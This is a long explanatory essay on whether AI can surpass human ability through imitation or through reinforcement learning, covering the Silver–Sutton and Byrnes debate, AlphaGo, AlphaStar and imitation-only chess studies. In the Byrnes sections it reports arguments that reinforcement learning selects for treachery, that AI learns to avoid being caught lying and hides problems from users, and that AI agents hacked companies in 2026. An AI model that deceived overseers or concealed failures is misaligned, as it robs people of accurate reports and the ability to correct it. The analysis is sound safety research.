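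Researchers who read a model's probabilities instead of asking it for an answer have found something closer to superhuman ability. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 recent abstracts and altered a copy of each so that it reported a different result. Neuroscientists picked the real abstract 63.4% of the time. The researchers counted whichever version was more predictable to a model as its choice, and 15 models averaged 81.4%. Base models did better than versions tuned for chat. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were also using the background and methods. Several checks found no sign that they had memorised the abstracts. Items that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others, but they were not the ones that people found hard, which fits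 Yudkowsky's guess that predictors would not think like us.

Choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier than predicting a result from scratch, and fairly small models did about as well as larger ones, so the models' success may reflect broad familiarity with the literature more than deep insight. The two studies also differ in how well confidence tracked accuracy. In the neuroscience test, models were right more often when the gap between their probabilities for the two versions was larger. In the study by Sehwag and colleagues, the confidence that models stated in words was nearly useless. Models' probabilities may contain information about their reliability that their stated confidence does not, or the two sets of questions may be too different to compare. Researchers could find out by using both methods on the same new experiments. If a model's probabilities picked out the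 true results far more often than the best experts could, while its written predictions did no better than theirs, that would be strong evidence of hidden superhuman ability.

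## The case that going beyond humans takes a different kind of learning

Some researchers accept that imitation can take AI only to about human level, but still expect AI to go far beyond it because they expect developers to use another way of learning. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, advocate this as a research programme, while Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, warns about it.

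### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably can't, on its own, produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. Human data also can't include theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered yet. A fixed procedure for generating synthetic data doesn't solve the problem, because an improving system soon outgrows it. The data has to improve as the system does, which happens if the system learns by acting and observing the results.

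Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems and was the first to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using software that checks proofs.

The agents Silver and Sutton envision would learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, whereas a chatbot usually starts afresh with each conversation. They would act on the world directly, for instance by running code or controlling laboratory equipment, and their rewards would come from measured results. They could also reason in ways that people don't, and plan with a world model, which learns to predict the effects of their actions.

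The change in rewards is the most relevant to the ceiling. In RL from human feedback, people judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. If they don't see the merit of an unusual strategy, training discourages it, and Silver and Sutton call the result an "impenetrable ceiling". Silver and Sutton would reward a cake recipe according to whether people liked the cake, not what an expert thought of the recipe beforehand. People can still supply the reward, as long as they are reporting what happened when the answer was used.

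RL with verifiable rewards already makes agents somewhat less dependent on people. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes between where the reward comes from and who designs the experience. A proof checker can supply the rewards while people still choose the problems. Silver and Sutton want agents to depend less on people for both.

### Ineffable Intelligence

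Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is taking a more radical approach than the essay's. The essay objects only to relying on imitation alone, and AlphaProof began with human proofs. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a plan for a "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to science through its own experience, with no pretraining and no human data. They write for Sequoia, a venture capital firm that co-led the company's first funding round, so they have a stake in its success. Silver's reasoning, as Constantin (2026) summarises it in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, is that language models only recombine what people have already written, while agents in simulated worlds could discover things that nobody has written down.

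The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the six people who joined as "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Google Cloud is supplying the computing power, on Nvidia chips, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

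Ineffable Intelligence has not yet shown any results. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, which covers events up to September 2026, found no paper, demonstration or benchmark score. Its median forecast for a first public result is November 2027, most likely in games or simulated environments. The evidence for learning without human data therefore still comes mostly from games, where the rules define success and practice is easy. Nobody has shown that an agent can learn language or do science this way.

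Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have cofounded a different company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, Silver's simulated worlds may prepare agents poorly for the real one.

### Two sources of ability

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), reaches a similar view of imitation by asking how an AI can do anything impressive. An AI that founded a company and ran it for years would need to make a long series of good decisions, which random choices would practically never produce. Byrnes sees only two explanations for such success that work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same.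 The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has preferred outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. RL agents and planning programs mostly work this way.

A language model that learns to expect the letter "a" will write "a" in the same place, so an observation turns directly into behaviour. People have no close equivalent, since hearing a word and saying it involve different signals in the brain. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that people copy others only when they want to, as when they take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it. A pretrained model needs no motive to copy, and it picks up human habits and desires along with skills. An RL agent that watches people learns only facts about them, which it can use to pursue whatever goals it already has.

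Byrnes credits imitation with 99% of the competent behaviour of the language models of 2025. To illustrate this, he made up some probabilities that a model would produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RL from human feedback and 30% after RL with verifiable rewards. On a logarithmic scale, the contributions are

pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits

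all later training: log₂(0.3 / 10⁻³) ≈ 8 bits

This gives pretraining about 95% of the total, which is close to his estimate. But many of the 156 bits only get the model from random characters to readable mathematics, while the last 8 turn a model that nearly always fails into one that often succeeds. If nobody had ever found a proof, the chance of success after pretraining might be far below 0.1%, and RL would have to contribute much more. Byrnes cites several studies that play down the role of RL, including Yue and colleagues'. He also says his rule of thumb may stop being true as developers scale RL up, and that people should then worry more about deception.

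### How both branches lose the safety of imitation

Byrnes argues that the safety of imitation will be lost whichever way AI develops. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond human data, and a different type of AI that searches for ways to reach its goals will eventually overtake them. If someone finds a way to take language models far beyond human data, they will do it by making the models search in this way too. He expects the first outcome but thinks both are about equally dangerous.

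He considers this kind of search ruthless by default. If an AI's goal is to make someone happy, a powerful search will look for whatever is most likely to achieve that, which might include drugging the person. An AI that loses reward whenever someone catches it lying learns to avoid getting caught.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge some of these risks. People would have fewer chances to intervene with an agent that pursues long-term goals on its own, and might find its reasoning harder to interpret. But they also expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it. Developers could also make the reward adjustable. A network would combine measurements to suit the user's goal, such as heart rate and sleep for fitness, and the user's feedback would gradually correct the network. If an agent started making far too many paperclips,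 signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Physical experiments also take time, which might limit how fast AI could improve itself.

Physical experiments cause real delays in drug trials, but mathematics and software don't require them. The adjustable reward depends on honest feedback, but an agent rewarded for satisfying a user also gains by hiding problems from that user. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their approach can't guarantee perfect alignment.

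Byrnes expects language models to become less safe gradually. In his account, pretraining produces a lot of nice behaviour that stays nice when circumstances change, a little that would turn treacherous given the opportunity, and some that is grumpy or incoherent. RL from human feedback removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behaviour, but it can't distinguish real niceness from the treacherous kind, so their ratio stays the same. RL with verifiable rewards then selects for success by any means, which he thinks favours treachery. The models become more competent but the ratio gets worse, and he doesn't know whether better methods could avoid this entirely. He is guessing at the proportions, based partly on users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

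A commenter on the 2026 post objected that RL might turn a language model into an agent with human-like goals, since the model started out as an imitation of people. People also pursue goals, and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, but he credits social instincts that evolution built into the brain, and nobody yet knows how to write such instincts into a reward function. His argument therefore doesn't prove that an AI that pursues goals must be ruthless, only that something would have to make it decent. For language models, that could be what survives of their pretraining. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes 2026 cases of AI agents hacking other companies, which suggest that this is not always enough.

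### The sealed-box test

Byrnes argues from human history that imitation has a limit. People invented language, science and industry with much the same brains as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa, and nobody supplied them with training data. In the comments on his post, he imagines sealing millions of copies of a language model in a box with a virtual world and running them for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would make scientific and technological progress comparable to humanity's.

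Byrnes thinks this is impossible for language models as we know them, because of how they would have to store what they discover. They could keep new textbooks in their context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time, but he says models struggle with large amounts of interconnected material when it is very different from anything in their weights. The alternative is to update the weights, and then something has to decide which new ideas are worth keeping. If the copies kept whatever seemed right to them, their errors would build up until the whole system went off course. He believes only a goal-directed way of choosing could work for that long. Over the centuries, the results of those choices would also replace what the models had learned from people.

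Mathematics may be a partial exception, because a proof checker in the box could reject false proofs indefinitely. But it could not help the copies judge which true theorems were worth building on, and most sciences have no comparable tool.

The same commenter replied that people in the box would succeed, so a model that failed would be a bad imitation of people. A perfect imitator would invent writing, as people did. It might not even need a better memory. Capable adults who forgot everything after an hour, but who already knew how to write, might still invent many things by taking obsessive notes. They would pursue goals, but human social instincts would restrain them, and perhaps a model could learn both the goal pursuit and the restraint by imitation.

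Byrnes answered that he thinks models imitate people more than superficially. A model can imitate "Joe today" or Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate the way Joe changes during that month, at least not well enough to apply the same process to a completely different subject. A model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people learning category theory would learn the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of something new.

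Researchers could test this claim without waiting thousands of years. They could train a model on many records of people learning, give it a subject missing from its data, and see whether it keeps improving for weeks without human help. Success would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view, though it would not show that the model could continue for centuries. The commenter thought a language model with RL and perhaps some change to its memory could probably pass the full test, but expected that developers would accidentally make it ruthless unless they were very skilled or very lucky.

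### Which forecasts the results of 2026 bear on

In February 2026, Byrnes wrote that language models would never "figure things out way beyond the human-created training data" if they continued to rely mainly on imitation. The proofs that language models produced later that year are hard to reconcile with Silver's view that such models only recombine what people have written, unless "recombine" covers most of what mathematicians do. The proofs are less direct evidence against Byrnes's claim, because the leading models have also been trained with a great deal of RL. If the RL made the difference, his second scenario may already have begun. If RL mostly brought out what the models had learned in pretraining, then imitation can take them further than he thought.

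None of these results comes close to passing the sealed-box test. The mathematician Timothy Gowers discussed them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), written in early August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He argued that the models could not yet be better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics because, at their speed, they would then have produced many more results. Many more have followed, so this argument is now weaker. In late November, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) still described human researchers as setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies, both of which the models would have to do themselves in the sealed box.

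Byrnes's *My AGI safety research* (4 December 2026) repeats his view that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. Of his claims, the year's results most challenge his forecast that superintelligence will come from a new type of AI, because they make it more plausible that developers will reach it by modifying language models. He has said that the route hardly matters to his conclusion, but it does affect how the danger would arrive. The safety that comes from imitation could last until someone invents a new type of AI, or it could decline gradually as developers modify the language models in products that people already use.

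## What self-play found in Go and StarCraft that human games did not teach

Games offer the clearest comparison between learning from people and learning from results, because DeepMind trained the same kind of network both ways and had the resulting programs play each other. DeepMind started with Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. People have played Go for thousands of years, so a program that imitates people has plenty of good examples to copy.

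### How AlphaGo used human games

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 learned from both human games and self-play. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the next move in games between skilled human players, which is the Go equivalent of next-token prediction. It then improved a copy of this network by having it play against its own earlier versions, with winning as the reward. The improved copy beat the original in about 80% of their games without looking ahead.

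AlphaGo also had a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind tried to train this on human games too, but there were not enough of them, and the network mostly memorised who had won. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* gives its error as 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team solved the problem by having the self-play network generate 30 million more games.

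During a match, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combined these networks. It simulated many possible continuations of the game, and at each position s in a simulation it followed the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached by playing move a from position s, and P(s, a) is the probability the policy network gives that move. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from s, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the search has seldom tried and to which the policy network gives a high probability. To evaluate a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a "rollout", in which a simpler network quickly played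 the game to its end. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

AlphaGo's search took its prior move probabilities from the network trained to imitate people, even though the copy trained further by self-play was the better player. *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?* points out that the human-trained network worked better inside the search. DeepMind guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play concentrates on a single best one.

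### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, which AlphaGo won, it played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge. Go players traditionally advised strongly against such a move so early in the game, and Envisioning's *Move 37* recounts that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

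The formula shows how the search could choose the move even though the policy network, which imitated human players, counted against it by giving it such a low probability. After a million simulations from the current position, an untried move with P = 0.0001 has a second term of 0.1c, while a move with P = 0.3 that the search has already tried 300,000 times has a second term of only about 0.001c. Unless the likelier move's average evaluation is much higher, the search will try the unlikely one, and after that the unlikely move's evaluation matters more and more. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* infers that this evaluation must have been very high to overcome such a low probability. The evaluation came from the rollouts and from the value network, which had learned from self-play.

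The 1 in 10,000 figure estimates how likely the players in the training games were to choose the move, and the best players might still find such a move. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had about the same estimated probability, and AlphaGo lost that game, its only loss of the match. A single surprising move is therefore weak evidence that self-play goes beyond what people can find. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, is much better evidence because it was trained without human games.

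### The same network trained on people and on itself

AlphaGo Zero used one network to give both a probability for each move, p(a), and an estimate of the winner, v. It began with random weights and played against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. After a game, the algorithm adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty for large weights. In this formula, z is the actual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and π(a) is the share of the search's attention that went to move a.

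The second term is the same measure of error that developers use to pretrain a language model, with the search in place of the human author. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore also learns by imitation, through distillation from its own search, which usually picks much stronger moves than the network would alone. As the network improves, it guides the search better, so the search improves too, and a ceiling at the search's level doesn't hold the system back for long.

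To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. In a test on professional games, the human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-trained network. But when the two played each other, with each network guiding a search, the self-trained player was winning within its first 24 hours of training.

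A network trained without any human games still chose the same move as professionals about half the time, presumably because many of their moves are good. Silver and colleagues also list a lower error for the self-trained network (0.177) than for the human-trained one (0.207) in predicting who won professional games, although they write that the human-trained network was better at this.

The experiment can't separate the benefit of a better teacher from the benefit of more data. The human-trained network had a fixed collection of amateur games and saw only the move that somebody played in each position. The self-trained network had 4.9 million new games, with search results for every position. This matters little for the ceiling, since a system that imitates people is limited in both its teacher and its data.

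After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee, under the same conditions as Lee's match. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games and compared the versions on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 had a rating of 3,144, the one that beat Lee 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. These ratings include the search; AlphaGo Zero's network was far weaker without it. No human player has gone above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. If the human and machine scales match, the best human player in history could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

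AlphaGo Master came between these versions, with a rating of 4,858. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games did not keep it near human level. Master then lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, roughly the score expected from their ratings. The two programs also differed in their inputs and perhaps in how long they trained, so the result doesn't show that the human games held Master back. Master is more relevant to language models than AlphaGo Zero is, because they also start by imitating people.

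Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use. After 47 hours the one it played most was common among professionals, but it later preferred a variation that nobody had known. It was slow to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to Master in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts his conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

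DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied the same approach to Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and became superhuman at all three. In a commentary published with the AlphaGo Zero paper, the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote that AI based on reinforcement learning can perform much better than AI that relies on human expertise (Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017). DeepMind found that it needed both reinforcement learning and human expertise for the video game StarCraft II.

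### StarCraft II, where self-play needed a human start

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and they see only what is near their own units. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before anyone wins. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) found in *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* that standard RL agents made no significant progress on the full game.

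DeepMind's later program, AlphaStar, began by imitating people. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes training it first on 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, roughly the top 22%, and then on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. The resulting imitator reached an average rating of 3,699 on the official game server, above 84% of players. That is near the bottom of the first group it was trained on, and about 2,500 points below the minimum rating of the winners in the second.

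After 44 days of RL, AlphaStar had ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the game's three playable races, which put it above 99.8% of ranked players. Throughout training, the researchers kept it close to human play by penalising it for departing from the imitator's probabilities, much as developers do with chatbots, and often rewarding it for following strategies from human games. It still improved by more than 2,000 points, so a penalty for drifting from an imitator need not hold a system to the imitator's level.

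The researchers also measured how much the human data helped, using one map, one race and less training. They assigned a rating of zero to a program that never acts.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| The game's built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
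| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar played worse than the game's weakest built-in opponent. When reinforcement learning started from an agent trained to imitate human players, it added only 84 Elo points. Most of the improvement over that agent came from continuing to use human play as a guide during training.

The reason lies in how the program explores. Even two random Go players produce a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn something from its first games. In StarCraft, a program that has learned to fight with ground units does worse if it starts building aircraft without knowing how to use them, so RL discourages the experiment. The program would have to stumble on a long, precise series of actions before aircraft became useful. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says there was "almost no chance" of a system finding successful strategies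 in such a game without some prior knowledge.

That may be too strong as a general rule, because the test without human data used only limited training. OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, learned by self-play without human games and beat a professional team. But OpenAI had simplified some of the rules and designed the rewards by hand, so human knowledge still shaped the program's training.

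Self-play in StarCraft can also cycle. As in rock paper scissors, a program may keep switching to a strategy that beats its last one and eventually return to the first. DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents. It trained the main agents to beat all the others, including older versions of themselves, and trained "exploiters" to find their weaknesses.

Professional players were impressed by AlphaStar but did not describe it as superior in the way AlphaGo Zero was. Diego Schwimer thought its strategies were its own and wondered how much of the game professionals had explored. Dario Wünsch, who had worked with DeepMind on the restrictions that made the contest fair, said it didn't feel superhuman, and Grzegorz Komincz could still spot weaknesses. DeepMind had capped the program's speed, although Scientific American reports that some opponents saw actions in replays that would be extremely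 difficult for a person. AlphaStar is good evidence that RL can take a program trained to imitate people from competent to elite, but not that the result surpasses the best human players in a game like this.

### What people learned from the programs

If self-play finds things that people had missed, people should be able to learn from them. Shin, Kim and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They used the superhuman program KataGo to compare each move with the best alternative. The quality of human play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017.

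After AlphaGo, players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, a move that made a game unlike any previous one scored about 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09, so new moves were nearly as good as other moves on average.

Professionals seem to have understood at least part of what they saw in the programs' play, rather than only memorising moves. Their play improved even among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice. It also improved between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game is new. A historical trend can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports this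 explanation. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

These findings bear on the hardest meaning of "human level", which is what humanity could find out with more time. Professionals had worked on Go full-time for decades with little measurable progress, so they probably weren't about to find these ideas soon. Once they could study a program that had found the ideas, they improved within a couple of years.

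In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to teach such ideas to human chess players. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that were better reflected in AlphaZero's games than in human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's answers and tried new puzzles of the same kinds.

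In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked an opposing pawn to advance, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left a small weakness that made a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost.

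The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the answers and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The player who improved most went from none out of 12 to five, and the one who improved least went from six out of 16 to seven out of 15. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from knowing to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues had also discarded the great majority of candidate concepts because their AI student could not learn them well enough. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but it does not estimate how much.

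### The conditions that made self-play work

Silver and colleagues list what they built into AlphaGo Zero. It knew the exact rules, so its search could work out the position after any series of moves. It also had a scoring method that a program could apply to any finished game. Human scoring can be ambiguous if play stops before the boundaries of territory are settled, so the researchers used a stricter method in training.

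Self-play also allowed far more practice than a person could get. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many as AlphaGo Zero did in three days. And self-play always gave the program an opponent of about its own strength.

StarCraft II shows that some of these conditions matter less than others. AlphaStar did not search ahead through exact future positions and could not see everything its opponent was doing. Human games helped make up for the difficulty of exploring. But every game still ended with a clear winner, and AlphaStar could play as many simulated games as the computers allowed.

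Language models resemble AlphaStar more than AlphaGo Zero because they need to start from human data. Pretraining gives them a reasonable chance of making attempts that RL can reward, as imitation did for AlphaStar. In formal mathematics and some programming, a verifier can take the place of the game's rules, which is how AlphaProof learned. Attempts are also easy to generate, but someone or something still has to supply problems of suitable difficulty. In Go, the opponent does this automatically.

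Most ordinary language tasks don't even have a clear winner. No program can determine with certainty which of two legal opinions is sounder or which history of a war is more accurate. A reward model can score them, but it is trained on human judgments and can reproduce their mistakes. Developers also can't try a medical recommendation millions of times and see what happens to the patient. A model could simulate the patient, but it would then be training on its own predictions about medicine, including the wrong ones. A debate between two copies of the model doesn't remove this problem, because both may make the same error and no rule of the game will expose it.

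## Whether a model can outdo the people it imitates without any reward

On tasks where no program can judge which answer is best, a model may have little to rely on besides what it learned by imitation. Experiments show that it can still outperform every person it learned from. In the clearest case, a model trained only on the games of chess players rated up to 1,000 played at a rating of about 1,500. That is a large gain, but 1,500 is still an ordinary amateur's level, and nobody has yet shown a model making a major scientific discovery by imitation alone.

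### Chess players whose mistakes cancel out

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small networks on games from the chess website Lichess. They limited the games to players rated up to 1,000 for one network, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for the third. Each network learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The records included the result, but the networks received no rules, no board and no reward for winning.

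The researchers then rated each network from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. The networks with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached about 1,500, but the one with a limit of 1,500 did not exceed its limit. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95%.

The networks did this only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest options. If a model gives option i the probability p(i), then at temperature τ it picks that option with probability

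p(i)^(1/τ) / Σ p(j)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the options. At τ = 1, the model plays each move as often as it expects the players to. As τ approaches zero, it nearly always plays the likeliest move. The two successful networks reached their highest ratings at τ = 0.001.

Suppose three players face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one but finds the right move in the other two. A perfect imitator of the group gives the right move a probability of 2/3 in every position, so at τ = 1 it averages two out of three, the same as each player. Lowering τ makes it favor the most likely move, which works like a majority vote, so it plays the right move 80% of the time at τ = 0.5 and about 99.9% of the time at τ = 0.1.

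The right move doesn't even have to be anyone's favourite. Suppose two players each choose it 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, the first always makes one blunder and the second always makes another. On average, the right move gets 40% and each blunder gets 30%, so the right move still wins the vote.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. If k players contribute equally to the data, an ideal imitator's average score R at τ = 1 is the mean of theirs:

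R(imitator) = (1/k) Σ R(player i) ≤ R(best player)

An imitator at this temperature can therefore never beat its best source. It can at a low enough temperature if always choosing the most likely move would beat that source. The proof assumes that the players all face the same mix of positions, that the network has unlimited data and can fit it perfectly, and that the test positions could have come up in training. The proof also covers a single player who makes random mistakes, whom an imitator can beat by leaving them out.

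In the chess experiment, lowering the temperature improved the 1,000-limit network's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably until they make one terrible move.

Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the players make. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the 1,500-limit network failed. In their view, a player rated 1,000 is roughly a 1,500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1,500 player isn't a 2,000 player with random mistakes. They found that players chose less varied moves as the rating limit rose, but they could measure this only in positions that came up often, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. The three networks were also the same size, and a network that small, playing without a board, may be unable to get much beyond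 1,500.

The authors caution that the result offers no evidence that a model could produce solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, describes three ways an imitator could beat its sources. "Skill denoising" is the cancelling of errors, "skill selection" is relying on whichever source knows the subject, and "skill generalization" is combining what different sources know to answer a question that none of them could.

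To test all three, the researchers needed facts that no model had already learned. They took a network of real facts, such as who was born where, and replaced the names with invented ones. They created simulated experts, each with some true beliefs and, in most tests, some false ones, and had each expert write short paragraphs about its beliefs. They trained a language model on these paragraphs and then asked it to complete sentences about the invented world.

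In the denoising test, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts. With 100 experts and a temperature of zero, the model was right more than 80% of the time. The true answer to a question got only about a fifth of the votes, but the false answers were so scattered that usually none got as many. At a temperature of 1, the model did about as well as a single expert.

Real people often share misconceptions, and then a vote fails. Selection can still work if people write mostly about what they know. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who write equal amounts. Each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's, and devotes 90% of their writing to their own field. On a test divided equally between the fields, each would score 50%. An imitator would score

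0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

even at τ = 1. This doesn't contradict the chess theorem, which assumes that all the sources contribute equally on every question. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that an imitator can beat both at τ = 1 only if

E[(r(a, x) − r(b, x)) × (g(a, x) − g(b, x))] > 0

Here r(a, x) is how well expert a does on question x, g(a, x) is expert a's share of the writing on x, and E is the average over all questions. On the whole, experts who know more about a question have to write more about it. In the experiment, the model got nearly everything right even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

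Generalization was much harder. One expert might know which country a person came from, and another might know that country's capital. The model had to name the capital of the person's country, which neither expert could do. The researchers trained it on 80,000 two-step facts of this kind in which a single expert knew both halves. It learned almost all the individual facts, but correctly answered only 34% of the questions that combined two experts' knowledge. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20%.

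Rewording the training paragraphs in various ways raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%, but that made the problem one of selection again, because some expert knew the answer to each step.

Selection could make a model as good as the best source in every field, but it would add nothing to what people have already recorded. Denoising could take the model past the best person in a field, to the extent that this person makes slips that others don't. But denoising couldn't lead the model to prefer an idea that hardly any of its sources had.

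Only generalization produces answers that none of the sources knew, so only generalization could in principle let a model surpass the best human in every field. In the experiment, the model produced such answers by combining facts that people already knew. This may not be a severe limit, because many real discoveries also consist largely of connecting things that different people knew. But combining two facts is a very small discovery, and the model usually failed to do it without writing out the steps. Abreu and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework leaves out "skill discovery".

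### People against models at predicting text

Models passed people long ago at imitation itself, as Shlegeris and colleagues found in their 2022 guessing experiment. Combining people's guesses may not help much. They cite a study of a podcast transcript in which the combined guesses of 50 people got the next word right 28% of the time, while the older model GPT-2 got it right 36% of the time.

Training scores a model on the probabilities it gives to all the possible next tokens, not just on whether it guesses the most likely one. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They showed 54 people a passage and two possible next tokens, one from the real text and one from a small language model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. From 1,640 comparisons, they estimated people's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally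 likely tokens a predictor is choosing between. People did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, which had 117 million weights.

This estimate is rough because participants had to choose from 11 fixed probabilities, and some found the scoring hard to follow. People who know a language well may also be bad at putting numbers on their expectations, which would make them look like worse predictors than they are.

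Even if the estimate is about right, it is only weak evidence about the ceiling. GPT-2 predicted text better than people but wrote less coherently than they did. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to judge how likely each plausible one is, including rare names that hardly anybody remembers. A model can therefore be far better than humans at imitating people and still be worse than those people at what they were trying to do.

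### Training only on old text

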